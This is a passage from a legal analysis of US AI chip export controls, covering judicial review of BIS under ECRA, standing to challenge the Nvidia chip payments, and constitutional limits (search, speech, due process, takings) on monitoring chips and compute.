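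The government's best precedent might be *Biden v. Missouri* (2022), in which the Supreme Court upheld a vaccine requirement for millions of healthcare workers under a statute that did not mention vaccines. Congress had given the health department a general power to set safety requirements for healthcare facilities, and the case shows that the executive does not always need more specific statutory language. But the department had regularly required those facilities to take other safety precautions, whereas no President has regulated AI training under the allocation power.

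During a war, the President could also cite his authority as commander in chief, though Truman's defeat in the steel case shows that courts would not accept every wartime order affecting industry at home.

Thomas would also object that only Congress can make the basic rules under which people lose their liberty or property, though he would let it delegate nearly all its power over foreign trade. A training cap enforced with fines or prison would probably be such a rule. Most of the Court has not adopted his view, and the DPA's references to national defense and scarcity would likely satisfy the usual nondelegation test.

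The cap would still probably fail, because all four factors weigh against it. The six Justices who accept the major questions doctrine in domestic cases would struggle to find clear authorization for it. The other three might reach the same result by asking whether Congress has ever used "allocate" that way, as Kagan asked about "regulate."

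## Who can challenge a chip rule in court

ECRA takes away the usual way of suing BIS. Under the review that remains, a company has to show much more than an ordinary misreading of the statute. A judge could therefore conclude that BIS misread "transfer" when it applied its data center rule to chips already in Malaysia, and still leave the rule in force.

### What the exemption removes

Section 4821 of Title 50 of the U.S. Code exempts what officials do under the Export Control Reform Act (ECRA) from most of the Administrative Procedure Act (APA), the general law on federal agencies.

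Because the APA does not require BIS to consult the public first, BIS could put its November 2026 data center rule into force before considering comments. Congress does require the President to tell two of its committees in advance about proposed changes to the export regulations and to explain the reasons for them.

The loss of judicial review matters more. Under the APA, a company can ask a court to set aside a rule that is contrary to law, or one that is "arbitrary" or "capricious", which usually means that the agency ignored important evidence or gave no sensible explanation. Most agencies would have to give a court a good reason for choosing a threshold like BIS's 12,000,000 TPP rather than one twice as high, but BIS doesn't because it is exempt from this review.

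The exemption has two exceptions, both about the procedures for civil penalties. A company gets a formal hearing if BIS wants to fine it, but not if BIS refuses it a license. The exemption covers only what officials do under ECRA, so if the Commerce Department used IEEPA to make cloud companies identify their foreign customers, those companies could still bring an ordinary APA suit.

### Constitutional claims

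The CIA dismissed an employee after he told the agency he was gay. In *Webster v. Doe* (1988), the Supreme Court held that he could not use the APA to contest the director's decision, because the law let the director fire people at his discretion. But he could argue that the dismissal violated the Constitution, because Congress must say so very clearly if it wants to keep constitutional claims out of court. ECRA contains no such statement, and Dong relies on *Webster* to argue that judges can hear a constitutional challenge to the chip payments.

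A judge would decide an Export Clause claim on its merits, and the challenger would not have to meet the harder test for statutory claims. The challenger could still lose. When FedEx argued that BIS's penalty rules denied it due process, a district court heard the claim and rejected it because the rules were rationally connected to protecting national security.

The Supreme Court held in *Dalton v. Specter* (1994) that a President who exceeds a statute does not automatically violate the Constitution, so challengers can't turn every statutory argument into a constitutional one. Dong's argument that only Congress can tax therefore fits the original 15 percent deal better than the 25 percent tariff, because the government would answer that the tariff dispute is about what Section 232 means. ECRA's exemption doesn't protect the tariff itself, though, and importers have long challenged Section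 232 tariffs in the Court of International Trade.

### Ultra vires review

Before Congress passed the APA in 1946, people harmed by an official's unlawful act could ask a judge to order the official to stop. They can still bring this kind of suit, called an "ultra vires" ("beyond the powers") claim. Judge Millett (2022), writing for the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., set out the conditions in *Federal Express Corporation v. United States Department of Commerce*. Congress must not have expressly barred all judicial review, and the challenger must have no other procedure for obtaining review. The agency must also have plainly exceeded its powers and violated "a specific prohibition in the statute that is clear and mandatory".

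Companies suing BIS lose on the last condition. They can meet the first two fairly easily, because ECRA withdraws APA review and offers no substitute, and the government had stopped contesting those two by the time of the FedEx appeal.

In 2017, BIS accused FedEx of 53 violations for carrying aircraft parts to recipients in France and Pakistan that were on the Entity List. According to BIS, the company's screening software flagged a recipient only if its name exactly matched the listed one. FedEx paid $500,000 to settle. It then sued over BIS's view that a carrier can be liable for aiding a violation it knew nothing about.

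FedEx argued that, because Congress had withdrawn only APA review, the court should ask simply whether BIS had exceeded the statute. Millett rejected this argument because it would have restored the kind of suit Congress had prohibited. She found no blatant error. ECRA requires willfulness for criminal penalties but mentions no state of mind for civil ones, and an earlier decision had let BIS punish companies for unknowingly "causing" violations. She added that courts owe the executive special deference on national security.

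The same court reached the opposite result two years later. In *Amazon Services LLC v. United States Department of Agriculture*, Chief Judge Srinivasan (2024) set aside a $1 million fine that the department had imposed on Amazon because foreign sellers shipped illegal meat products and lime leaves to its warehouses. The statutes covered anyone who would "aid, abet, cause, or induce" an unlawful import, and the department cited the FedEx decision to argue that Amazon's knowledge was irrelevant. Amazon was entitled to ordinary review, so it only had to show an ordinary legal error.

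The cases differed in more than the type of review. In 2023 the Supreme Court had explained that aiding and abetting generally requires conscious participation in the wrongdoing, and Srinivasan also noted that food import laws are less central to national security than export controls. Still, the comparison gives a fair idea of what FedEx lost when Congress exempted BIS from the APA.

BIS's other 2022 win was against a Chinese textile company it had put on the Entity List for human rights abuses. In *Changji Esquel Textile Co. Ltd. v. Gina Raimondo*, Judge Katsas reasoned that inferences from what Congress left out can settle close cases but cannot establish a clear and mandatory prohibition. He also doubted that a company can bring an ultra vires claim when BIS breaks its own regulations.

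The textile company had argued that BIS lacked the power to act on human rights abuses because a pending bill would have added them to the statutory grounds. Judge Katsas gave the bill no weight. A court would probably respond in much the same way to data center operators who cite the Remote Access Security Act against BIS.

The Supreme Court's *Nuclear Regulatory Commission v. Texas* (2025) confirmed that this review is narrow. Texas and a local ranching and oil business opposed a license to store spent nuclear fuel in the state. Neither could sue under the ordinary procedure because neither had been a party to the licensing proceeding, so they argued that the license was ultra vires. Justice Kavanaugh, writing for six Justices, rejected this as an attempt to "dress up a typical statutory-authority argument" as an ultra vires claim. He also quoted the D.C. Circuit's description of such claims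 as "essentially a Hail Mary pass", meaning a desperate attempt that is unlikely to succeed.

At least two legal experts thought the ruling might limit ultra vires review (Farah, 2025, *Supreme Court narrows path to challenge NRC decisions*). The change is probably small for BIS because the D.C. court already applied nearly the same test. The ruling mainly makes it harder for an exporter to get a more favorable test by suing in another part of the country.

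### How chip rules would fare

The data center rule would probably survive this test, even for chips already abroad. An operator could make a good argument that renting out a chip is not an in-country transfer, but ECRA does not forbid BIS from treating it as one. The Supreme Court said that this kind of dispute over statutory meaning does not qualify.

The ban on license fees gives challengers a better chance. Dong points out that the companies in the two 2022 cases could not identify a specific command that BIS had broken, whereas the fee ban is such a command. A judge would still have to find a plain violation of the ban, which is harder to show for the tariff than for the 15 percent deal.

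Suppose BIS instead required an Ohio hospital to get a license before buying H100s from a company in Austin. ECRA does not expressly forbid that, but Congress limited in-country transfers to those within a "foreign country", and a judge would probably find that limit clear. The hospital could also argue that BIS was not exercising a function under ECRA, so the APA exemption did not apply. FedEx tried a version of this argument in a footnote, and Millett dismissed it as a repackaging of its main claim. The argument would be more persuasive for a domestic sale.

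### Who has standing to challenge the chip payments

A federal court will hear a case only if the plaintiff has standing. The plaintiff must have suffered a concrete injury or face one soon, the challenged act must have caused it, and a ruling must be likely to fix it. The Congressional Research Service considers it uncertain who could meet these requirements to challenge the China payment arrangement. Nvidia has an obvious injury because it pays the charge, but if it won, the government could refuse its licenses.

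Dong proposes many other plaintiffs, who would need different remedies. Some would benefit only if the court cancelled the licenses, and others only if it cancelled the charge and left the licenses in place.

| Possible plaintiff | Injury | What the court must cancel | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rival chip sellers in China, such as Huawei | Sales lost to Nvidia | The licenses | Cancelling only the charge would help Nvidia |
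| Cloud companies | Chinese customers buy chips and stop renting | The licenses | Customers may leave for other reasons |
| American chip buyers | Late or more expensive chips | The licenses | Export conditions already protect US supply |
| Chinese chip buyers | Higher prices | The charge | They would rather pay than risk the supply |
| States that tax Nvidia | Less corporate tax | The charge | The loss is indirect |

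Dong's argument on causation is reasonable for the companies that want the licenses ended. Trump said he was allowing the sales in return for money, so harm from the sales can be traced to the payment. The argument is weak on remedy because BIS's licensing rule does not mention the 25 percent charge, so a judge could strike down the tariff and leave the rule in place. Nvidia would then save $7,500 on a $30,000 chip, and Huawei would face a cheaper competitor than before it sued. To have standing, Huawei would need to persuade the court that the licenses would be invalid without the charge.

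Cloud companies can cite a case in which the D.C. court let oil companies challenge an environmental rule that favored biofuel producers. Under that precedent, a plaintiff doesn't have to sell the same product as its rival. Dong notes that ByteDance, TikTok's Chinese parent company, rents computing from Amazon and Oracle, which could lose that business if ByteDance bought H200s. But since November 2026, BIS has restricted how much compute foreign data centers can supply to Chinese companies. A cloud company that lost a Chinese customer in Malaysia would now struggle to show that the H200 licenses caused the loss.

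American buyers could argue that making H200s for China uses factory capacity that would otherwise make newer chips for them. The government would reply that exporters must show this isn't the case to get a license. A buyer with a delayed order and a message from Nvidia explaining the delay could overcome that reply, but a general complaint about scarcity probably could not. All of these claims have weakened since Dong made them in January, because Nvidia has stopped shipping the chips to China.

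The states' theory depends on arithmetic. Most states tax a company's net income in proportion to its sales there:

State tax = state rate × net income × (sales in the state ÷ sales everywhere)

If Nvidia paid $600 million in duty and could not pass any of it on, a state with an 8 percent corporate income tax and a tenth of Nvidia's sales would lose $4.8 million in revenue. The Supreme Court has accepted the loss of specific tax revenue as an injury. In that case, Oklahoma required its power plants to burn local coal, which reduced the taxes Wyoming collected on Wyoming coal. Courts have been more skeptical when a federal policy lowers a state's general revenue. If the administration responded to a defeat in court by withdrawing the licenses, Nvidia would also lose the sales, and the state would collect even less.

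The best plaintiff may be one that sells nothing to China, such as a bank that had to pay the duty on H200s for its own small data center. It could seek a refund and has no export license to lose. It couldn't rely on the Export Clause or the ban on license fees, since it exports nothing, but it could argue that Section 232 does not authorize the tariff. The Commerce Secretary could try to end the case by granting the bank an exemption.

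### The shareholder suits

Two Nvidia stockholders sued the company in Delaware on January 14, 2026, the day Trump signed the tariff proclamation (Montgomery, 2026, *Nvidia Sued In Del. For US 'Tax' On Chip Deal With China*). They alleged possible conflicts of interest and unlawful agreements with the government, and asked for company records about the payments. They did not ask the court to cancel the arrangement. Shareholders often use such records to prepare a case against directors, but even a successful case would not bind BIS.

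In a later Delaware suit, filed in March, an Intel investor sued Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, the Commerce Department and Intel's chief executive over the sale of a tenth of Intel to the United States, according to Bloomberg Government's *Howard Lutnick, Intel CEO Sued Over Firm’s Sale of 10% to US* (2026). That case concerns the price and terms of the share sale. Bloomberg Law's *Supermicro Investor Sues Over Affiliates’ AI Smuggling Charges* (2026) describes another case, in which an investor accused the server maker of hiding illegal sales to China but did not dispute the export rules. As of early December 2026, no company or state appears to have sued the federal government over the chip payments.

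### When nobody sues

The Congressional Research Service observes that if nobody with standing sues, Congress's response may decide in practice whether the executive can keep making such deals. Committees can hold hearings, withhold money and demand documents. EconoTimes' *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case* (2026) reports that House Democrats were seeking records on a Singapore investigation into diverted chips, while lawmakers examined whether US officials had mishandled the matter. Members of the minority party generally can't force officials to hand over records. GAO found that BIS had suspended the Diffusion Rule improperly, but it can't order a remedy.

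The government can also bring a dispute to court itself. A company charged with violating the data center rule could argue in its defense that the rule goes beyond what ECRA allows. The judge would probably have to decide what the statute means, not just whether BIS's error was extreme. But willful violations carry up to 20 years in prison, so few executives would choose to test a rule this way. FedEx settled with BIS twice and both times waived its right to contest the settlement in court.

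### The case for keeping courts out

Congress had good reasons for the exemption. Buyers could use a 60-day comment period to learn which chips a rule would cover and stockpile them before it took effect. If a judge suspended a rule for a month, exporters could ship thousands of H100s that the government could not recover even if it won on appeal. A seller whose deal BIS wrongly blocks loses money, but can often make the sale later.

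Another argument for leaving listing decisions with BIS is its expertise. Moloney criticizes the Entity List for its delays and lack of transparency, but she argues that BIS should make these decisions because its specialists identify the foreign companies likely to divert American goods. She warns that limiting the agency's authority would make enforcement less efficient and less consistent.

These arguments support quick review and deference to BIS on the facts more than they support shielding its reading of the law from the courts. Congress could keep individual license decisions out of court and still let exporters challenge general rules, with a short deadline to sue and the rule staying in force during the case. It already allows something similar for nuclear licenses, where a party that loses before the Nuclear Regulatory Commission has 60 days to go to a federal appeals court.

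## Searches, speech and due process limits on monitoring chips

ECRA keeps most challenges to BIS out of court, but not constitutional ones. Companies could bring several constitutional challenges to a rule that made them report on their chips, even if a statute clearly authorized the rule. The most important is that the rule amounts to an unreasonable search, which the Fourth Amendment forbids. The strength of that claim depends on what officials would learn from the reports.

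| Kind of monitoring | What officials learn | Whose privacy is involved |
|---|---|---|
| Registry of owners | Who has advanced chips, how many and where | The owner's |
| Chip that reports its location | Whether the chip is roughly where it should be | The owner's |
| Cloud usage records | How much compute each customer uses | The cloud company's and the customer's |
| Inspection of the work | The data, code and models on the chips | Mainly the customer's |

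### Customers' records and the third-party doctrine

The government conducts a search when it intrudes on a reasonable expectation of privacy. Under the third-party doctrine, people generally lose that expectation in information they voluntarily give to someone else. The Supreme Court applied the doctrine to bank records in *United States v. Miller* (1976) and to the numbers a person dials in *Smith v. Maryland* (1979), so police did not need a warrant to get this information from the bank or phone company.

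*Carpenter v. United States* (2018) limited the third-party doctrine. Investigators had obtained 127 days of records showing which cell towers a robbery suspect's phone had used. The Court held, 5 to 4, that obtaining the records was a search and generally required a warrant, even though the phone company held them. The records gave a detailed history of the man's movements, and he had not really chosen to share them, because a phone connects to towers automatically and modern life is hard without one.

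The Court went further in June 2026 in *Chatrie v. United States*, where police investigating a credit union robbery had used a "geofence" warrant to get phone location data from Google. The Court held, 6 to 3, that this was a search despite the third-party doctrine, according to WilmerHale's *The Fourth Amendment Moves to the Cloud* (2026). The data covered a few hours, compared with days or months in *Carpenter* (UNC School of Government, *Supreme Court Rules that a Geofence Warrant Is a Search*, 2026). Justice Kagan wrote that people do not give up their privacy "just by doing the ordinary things cellphone users do" (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026).

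### When a business can refuse an inspection

Companies can also object to searches of their own records. Los Angeles required hotels to keep information about their guests and show it to any police officer who asked, and an owner who refused could go to jail. In *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015), the Supreme Court struck down the inspection rule, 5 to 4, because owners could not have a neutral decision-maker review a demand before they faced punishment for refusing it. The city could still make hotels keep the records, and it could demand them by administrative subpoena, which needs no warrant, as long as a hotel could contest the subpoena first.

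The Court has made an exception for "closely regulated" businesses, which officials may inspect without a warrant or prior review if the inspections are necessary and the law limits their timing and scope. In *Patel*, the majority said the Court had recognized only four such industries: liquor sales, gun dealing, mining and car junkyards. It refused to add hotels because nothing about running one poses a clear and significant risk to public welfare.

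The government could compare advanced chips to guns, since both are dangerous in the wrong hands and dealers in both need licenses for some sales. That comparison is reasonable for exporters, who have long had to keep records for BIS, but much weaker for an Ohio hospital with a few H100s or a cloud company with American customers. Neither has needed a license, and most of their computing is harmless. The government could avoid this dispute by letting companies contest a demand before it punishes them for refusing.

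### A registry of chip owners

A registry would be the easiest of the four to defend. In *California Bankers Association v. Shultz* (1974), the Supreme Court upheld rules that made banks report cash transactions above $10,000. A registry with a high threshold would be much like those reports. President Biden's 2023 order on AI asked for the location and total computing power of very large clusters.

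A registry that covered every chip and required constant updates would be legally riskier. In *Airbnb v. City of New York* (2019), a federal district court blocked a law that required home-sharing companies to give the city monthly data on nearly all their listings. The judge relied on *Patel* and objected to the city demanding so much data without any suspicion of wrongdoing.

### Chips that report their location

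A chip can help prove where it is by answering a signal from a server at a known place. Signals travel through optical fiber at about 200 kilometers per millisecond, so if the round trip between a server in Kuala Lumpur and the chip takes 10 milliseconds or less, the chip is at most about 1,000 kilometers away. That rules out Shanghai without revealing which building the chip is in.

The closest precedent is *United States v. Karo* (1984). Drug agents arranged for a seller to hide a radio beeper in a can of ether before the buyers took it. The Court held that transferring the can was not a search, but that monitoring the beeper inside private homes was. A chip that a manufacturer ships with a location mechanism resembles that can, but it usually sits in a data center, where its location reveals little about anyone's private life. A researcher who keeps an H100 at home would have a stronger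 Fourth Amendment claim, though an estimate accurate only to 1,000 kilometers would hardly intrude on the home.

Most of the chips the government wants to track are abroad. In *United States v. Verdugo-Urquidez* (1990), the Supreme Court held that the Fourth Amendment did not protect a Mexican citizen's property in Mexico from a search by American agents. A Malaysian company with chips in Kuala Lumpur would probably have no Fourth Amendment claim, but an American company with a data center there could still argue that a search was unreasonable.

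### The Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act would direct the Commerce Department to require a way to detect smuggled chips. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it 42 to 0 in March 2026, according to the Foundation for American Innovation's *Strengthening the U.S. Export Control Regime* (2026). It is one of three chip measures in the defense bill, which was not yet law as of December 9.

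The committee's version of the Chip Security Act, quoted in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), would require exported chips to have a "chip security mechanism" within a year of enactment. The mechanism would have to allow "reliable verification of whether the product has been illegally diverted", as far as practicable. The requirement would also cover reexports and in-country transfers abroad, but not sales within the United States.

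Commerce could choose periodic audits at the buyer's site as the mechanism, instead of a tracking device that sends location signals. An August 2025 draft, published by the House Rules Committee (2025), had called more specifically for a mechanism that "permits location verification". Rehman, who has no legal training, objects that "periodic" audits need not be random, so a smuggler could move chips before the inspectors arrive.

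The Semiconductor Industry Association opposed the bill in March, calling its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, said staff at Nvidia, a member of the association, had privately told him they could build the technology, though he had nothing from them in writing (Newsroom America, *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts*, 2026).

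BIS probably already has much of this power, since it can attach conditions to licenses, as it did for the H200. Requiring a Malaysian buyer to answer location checks or admit auditors would be a similar condition and would serve ECRA's purpose of keeping chips from unapproved users.

But BIS could not attach a condition to a sale to Poland that needs no license, though it could require licenses for Poland and then exempt chips that carry the mechanism. It would also struggle to add a condition to chips that a buyer already owns, unless the buyer resold them or changed their use. The Act's main effect would be to make Commerce impose the requirement even if BIS preferred not to.

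### Cloud records of compute use

A cloud company knows how many chips each customer rents and for how long. From this it can work out the most computing the customer could have done:

Maximum operations = number of chips × seconds rented × peak operations per second

A customer that rents 1,000 H100s for 30 days can perform at most about 2.6 × 10^24 16-bit operations, which is less than 3 percent of the 10^26 reporting threshold in Biden's order. The cloud provider can calculate this from its billing records without seeing the customer's work.

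Customers would have little Fourth Amendment protection for such records. *Compute Monitoring* (Lu 2025) compares them to the dialed numbers in *Smith*, because companies use both kinds of information for ordinary business purposes. *Chatrie* gives customers a new argument, but renting 1,000 H100s is not an ordinary activity for cellphone users, and the total does not reveal where anyone went.

More detailed records could reveal what a chip is being used for. Ansari (2026) reports in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* that software has identified AI training with 95 percent accuracy from measurements such as power use and network traffic, at least when customers were not trying to hide it. In *Naperville Smart Meter Awareness v. City of Naperville* (2018), a federal appeals court held that collecting a home's electricity use every 15 minutes was a search because the readings showed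 what people were doing inside. The court still upheld the program, partly because the city was not collecting the data to prosecute anyone. A monthly total of operations would therefore be legally safer for the government to collect than a reading every second.

The cloud company itself could rely on *Patel* if officials demanded its records with no chance of review. It could also cite the Stored Communications Act, which generally bars companies that offer computing services to the public from giving the government customers' records without a subpoena, a court order or another listed exception. An agency that wanted automatic reports on every large customer might need Congress to change that law.

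These records may soon matter more. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, told Shepardson and Freifeld that the defense bill would also make Commerce require licenses for remote access to AI chips. A cloud company could hardly comply without knowing who was using its chips and how much.

Billing records do not cover companies that train models on their own chips. A counter built into each chip could cover them, but Ansari finds that the technology still needs basic development. He cites an estimate that development would take 18 months to four years, and wide deployment another four years. The H100 already counts operations, but Nvidia designed those counters for debugging, and someone trying to cheat could probably alter them.

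### Inspecting encrypted work

A customer's data and code have much stronger protection. Lu argues that customers who encrypt their work keep a reasonable expectation of privacy in it, even on someone else's computers. Amazon, Microsoft and Google let customers hold their own encryption keys and offer "confidential computing", which isolates the work inside the hardware so that even the cloud company cannot read it. Lu compares this to leaving a locked container with someone else, which does not end the owner's expectation of privacy in its contents.

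The legal scholar Orin Kerr argued in 2001 that encryption cannot create an expectation of privacy. He compared it to writing in a foreign language, and said the Fourth Amendment has never stopped officials from translating a letter they already have. Others reply that a stranger can learn a language but cannot guess a modern encryption key. Kerr's argument also helps the government less here than it seems to, because it concerns data that officials already hold lawfully, whereas an inspection rule would make a cloud company hand over or open the customer's work.

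Encryption may matter less than Lu suggests, because customers have a good Fourth Amendment claim even without it. In *United States v. Warshak* (2010), a federal appeals court protected the contents of a man's emails even though his internet provider had the right to read them. Other courts have held that customers give up their claim when they accept terms allowing a company to scan their files. The major cloud companies' terms say that customers control their own data, so it is harder to argue that an AI developer using their services has given up its claim.

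The government might ask cloud companies to do the searching. A company that scans files for its own reasons is not bound by the Fourth Amendment, but one that does so because the law requires it may become the government's agent. Lu thinks Commerce's 2024 proposal on foreign cloud customers avoided this problem because it would have required companies to report only what they knew. A rule that made them open each large customer's code to look for dangerous models would not avoid it.

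None of this protects a customer from a rule that only counts operations. Lu accepts that such counts are probably outside the Fourth Amendment, and encrypting the work does not change how many chips the customer rented. But regulators cannot use a count to distinguish a dangerous model from a harmless one of the same size. To tell them apart, officials would need the developer's cooperation, a warrant or some other lawful way to see the work. The government might also have to pay for any trade secrets it disclosed.

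### Whether a limit on training restricts speech

A developer might also argue that a cap on training compute restricts its speech. The main precedents come from export controls on encryption in the 1990s. Daniel Bernstein, a mathematician, needed a license to publish an encryption program called Snuffle. In *Bernstein v. Department of Justice* (1999), a federal appeals panel held that source code, the form of a program that people write and read, can be protected speech. The court later withdrew the opinion to rehear the case. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), another appeals court also treated encryption source code as protected speech, but said judges should consider what the code can do when weighing the government's reasons for restricting it.

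Both cases were about publishing code, not running it. If Congress barred training runs above 10^26 operations, a developer could still publish and discuss its training algorithm. Mark and Scher conclude that the First Amendment does not cover hardware, probably protects training algorithms and probably does not protect model weights, because weights give instructions to a machine instead of expressing ideas to people. They compare weights to object code, the machine-readable form of a program, which they say the *Bernstein* court declined to protect. The panel left open whether object code is protected, so the precedent is weaker than they suggest.

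Developers have a better argument if they focus on what a model produces. Mark and Scher think the First Amendment probably protects text that people create with a language model. In *Minneapolis Star v. Minnesota Commissioner of Revenue* (1983), the Supreme Court struck down a special tax on the paper and ink that newspapers used, although paper and ink are not speech. A developer could argue that a language model needs compute just as a newspaper needs ink. The government would answer that Minnesota had singled out the press, whereas a general cap on compute would apply equally to a chatbot and a weather model.

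The Supreme Court's 2025 decision in *TikTok v. Garland* suggests how judges might handle the dispute. Congress had required TikTok's Chinese owner to sell the app or lose access to the American market. The Court assumed without deciding that the law burdened speech, then unanimously upheld it under "intermediate scrutiny". That standard requires a law to serve an important government interest unrelated to suppressing expression, without burdening substantially more speech than necessary. The Court accepted Congress's concern that China could collect data on 170 million American users.

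A cap based only on the number of operations would probably survive the same test if the government had good evidence that larger runs create dangers, such as models that help with cyberattacks. The cap would be harder to defend than the TikTok law, because it would bind American companies with no foreign owner and stop safe models along with dangerous ones. A rule that allowed or banned models because of the opinions in their output would face a much stricter test. So would a ban on publishing AI research, which Mark and Scher call a classic prior restraint.

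Companies could also object that reporting rules force them to speak. Lu expects courts to uphold requirements to report plain facts such as chip-hours and customer names, but doubts they would uphold a requirement to judge whether a customer's model could be used maliciously. She also argues that making a cloud company write software to defeat its own encryption is compelled speech. Apple made that argument in 2016, when the FBI wanted help unlocking a phone, but the FBI got in another way and the court never ruled. The customer's Fourth Amendment claim seems stronger because it does not depend on treating security software as a statement of opinion.

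### The right to see the evidence

If monitoring leads officials to act against a particular company, that company has a right to due process. In 2012, Ralls, an American company owned by two Chinese nationals, bought four wind farm projects near a Navy training site in Oregon. President Obama ordered Ralls to give them up on national security grounds. In *Ralls v. Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States* (2014), the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., held that the government should first have told Ralls what it planned to do, shown it the unclassified evidence and let it respond. The statute barred courts from reviewing the President's decision, but not from hearing Ralls's due process claim.

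Suppose officials ordered a cloud company to give up 5,000 H100s because usage records suggested that a Chinese military laboratory controlled them. Under *Ralls*, the company could demand the unclassified records, but not classified evidence, and try to show that officials had misidentified the customer. The government could still reach the same decision.

*Ralls* helps companies that already own property in the United States. An exporter waiting for a license has a weaker claim, because the Supreme Court has long held that nobody has a vested right to trade with foreign nations. A foreign company on the Entity List with no property or presence in the United States generally has no due process rights. Due process does not require a hearing for everyone affected by a general rule. Mark and Scher advise that if Congress creates licenses for AI training, it should define when a developer becomes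 entitled to one, since that would determine when due process protections begin.

### State "right to compute" laws

Some state lawmakers have tried to protect computing directly. Montana passed the first "right to compute" law in 2025. The American Legislative Exchange Council, which drafts bills for state legislators, offers a model *Right to Compute Act* that allows government restrictions on the lawful use of computing only if they are "demonstrably necessary and narrowly tailored" to a compelling interest. Few federal chip rules would easily meet that standard.

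But federal agencies would not have to pass this test, because the model act applies only to state and local government and provides that nothing in its main sections preempts federal law. A state could not change this by leaving those limits out, because the Constitution makes valid federal law supreme over state law. If BIS had authority from Congress to make a Montana data center report its chips, the owner could not refuse by citing the state's statute.

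A state can still decline to help enforce federal chip rules. In *Printz v. United States* (1997), the Supreme Court held that Congress could not make local sheriffs run background checks on gun buyers. Montana could likewise refuse to let its own officials inspect data centers for the Bureau of Industry and Security, which would then have to send federal inspectors.

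## When a restriction on property requires compensation

The government may have to compensate owners for a chip rule even if a statute clearly authorizes it and it violates no one's privacy or speech rights. Under the Fifth Amendment's Takings Clause, the government may not take private property for public use "without just compensation". The clause allows such takings but shifts their cost from the owner to taxpayers. The Supreme Court explained in *Armstrong v. United States* (1960) that the government should not make a few people bear burdens that the public as a whole should bear.

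A judge first asks whether the claimant owns any property that the government could have taken. If so, the judge asks whether the government appropriated or physically occupied the property and, if not, whether a regulation left it with no economic use. If neither is true, the judge applies the *Penn Central* test, which weighs the owner's losses and expectations along with the character of the government's action. Most disputes about regulation are decided under this test, and owners usually lose.

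### Whether there is property to take

Land, goods and contracts are property. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the Supreme Court held that trade secrets are too, because state law protected them as property. A permission that the government can withdraw usually does not count as property, so it is hard to claim compensation for a refused export license.

Ownership also has built-in limits. A landowner never had the right to flood the neighbors, so the government takes nothing by forbidding it. The Court has said that the government could likewise make a company remove a nuclear plant from an earthquake fault without compensation. Davidson and Mulvaney (2025), in *Per Se Non-Takings*, collect many situations in which courts reject a claim without weighing the owner's losses. The reason is sometimes a limit like these and sometimes a public need such as an emergency, law enforcement or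 national security.

### When the government appropriates or occupies property

The Supreme Court held in *Loretto v. Teleprompter Manhattan CATV Corp.* (1982) that a permanent physical occupation of property is always a taking, however little space it uses and however much it helps the public. New York had required landlords to let cable companies attach equipment to their apartment buildings, which on one owner's building meant a thin cable and a few small boxes. The usual payment to landlords under the law was one dollar, and the Court left open whether that was enough.

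*Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015) applied the same strict rule to goods. Under a New Deal program, raisin growers had to set aside part of their crop for the government, 47 percent in one season. They kept a right to any profit the government made from those raisins, but sometimes there was none. The Court held that the government must pay when it takes personal property, such as a car, just as it must when it takes a house. Officials had argued that growers gave up the raisins in exchange for permission to sell the rest. The Court rejected this argument, saying that selling raisins is not a special benefit that the government may grant in exchange for property.

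Even a temporary occupation can be a taking. A California regulation let union organizers onto farms for up to three hours a day, 120 days a year. In *Cedar Point Nursery v. Hassid* (2021), the Court held this was a taking because the state had appropriated the farmers' right to keep people out. The Court said agencies may still generally require access for ordinary inspections, such as health and safety checks, as a condition of a license or permit.

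### When a regulation leaves no economic use

David Lucas paid $975,000 for two beachfront lots in South Carolina, intending to build houses. Two years later, the state banned building there, and a trial court found that the lots had become worthless. In *Lucas v. South Carolina Coastal Council* (1992), the Supreme Court held that a regulation that removes all economically beneficial use of land is a taking, unless the owner never had the right to that use.

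The *Lucas* rule probably does not cover movable goods. Justice Scalia wrote in the same opinion that states have traditionally had a high degree of control over commerce, so an owner of goods "ought to be aware" that a new regulation might make them worthless. Marien (2024), in *TakeTok*, sees signs that this distinction between land and goods is weakening. Chief Justice Roberts wrote in *Horne* that the Takings Clause protects private property "without any distinction between different types". But Roberts was discussing physical takings, and *Horne* repeated Scalia's remark about regulation. Marien accepts that the distinction is still good law. If a regulation makes goods worthless, their owner therefore has to rely on the *Penn Central* test.

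### The Penn Central test

The owners of Grand Central Terminal wanted to build an office tower of more than 50 stories on top of it. New York City had designated the station a landmark and refused permission. In *Penn Central Transportation Co. v. New York City* (1978), the Supreme Court held that the refusal was not a taking, because the owners could still earn a reasonable return from the station and could transfer some of their unused building rights to nearby sites.

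The Court named three factors in such cases: the regulation's economic impact on the owner, its interference with the owner's "investment-backed expectations", and the character of the government's action. It called the inquiry "essentially ad hoc", and it has never set a percentage of lost value that entitles an owner to payment. In *Lucas*, it acknowledged that an owner whose land loses 95 percent of its value might get nothing.

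In *Monsanto*, the expectations factor depended on when the company had given the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) secret data about its pesticides. The agency planned to use or disclose some of that data. From 1972 to 1978, the pesticide statute guaranteed protection for trade secrets, so the Court held that disclosing data submitted in those years could be a taking. After 1978, the statute gave notice that the agency might use companies' data, and Monsanto submitted more anyway, so it had no reasonable expectation that the new data would stay secret. It had none for data submitted before 1972 either, because the law then contained no guarantee of secrecy and the government had long regulated the industry.

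To assess the character of the government's action, courts ask whether a regulation singles out a few owners, prevents harm, or gives the owners some benefit in return, according to *Per Se Non-Takings*. A regulation that resembles a physical invasion is more likely to be a taking than one that adjusts benefits and burdens across a whole industry.

### Choosing the property and the period

To measure economic impact, a court compares what the property lost with what it was worth:

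Share lost = (value before − value after) ÷ value before

The answer depends on what counts as the property. In *Murr v. Wisconsin* (2017), a family owned two adjoining lots on a river, one with a cabin and one vacant. Local rules barred them from selling or developing the vacant lot separately. The appraisals in the case give very different losses for one lot and for both:

| Property considered | Value without the rule | Value under the rule | Share lost |
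|---|---|---|---|
| Vacant lot alone | $398,000 | $40,000 | 90% |
| Both lots together | $771,000 | $698,300 | 9% |

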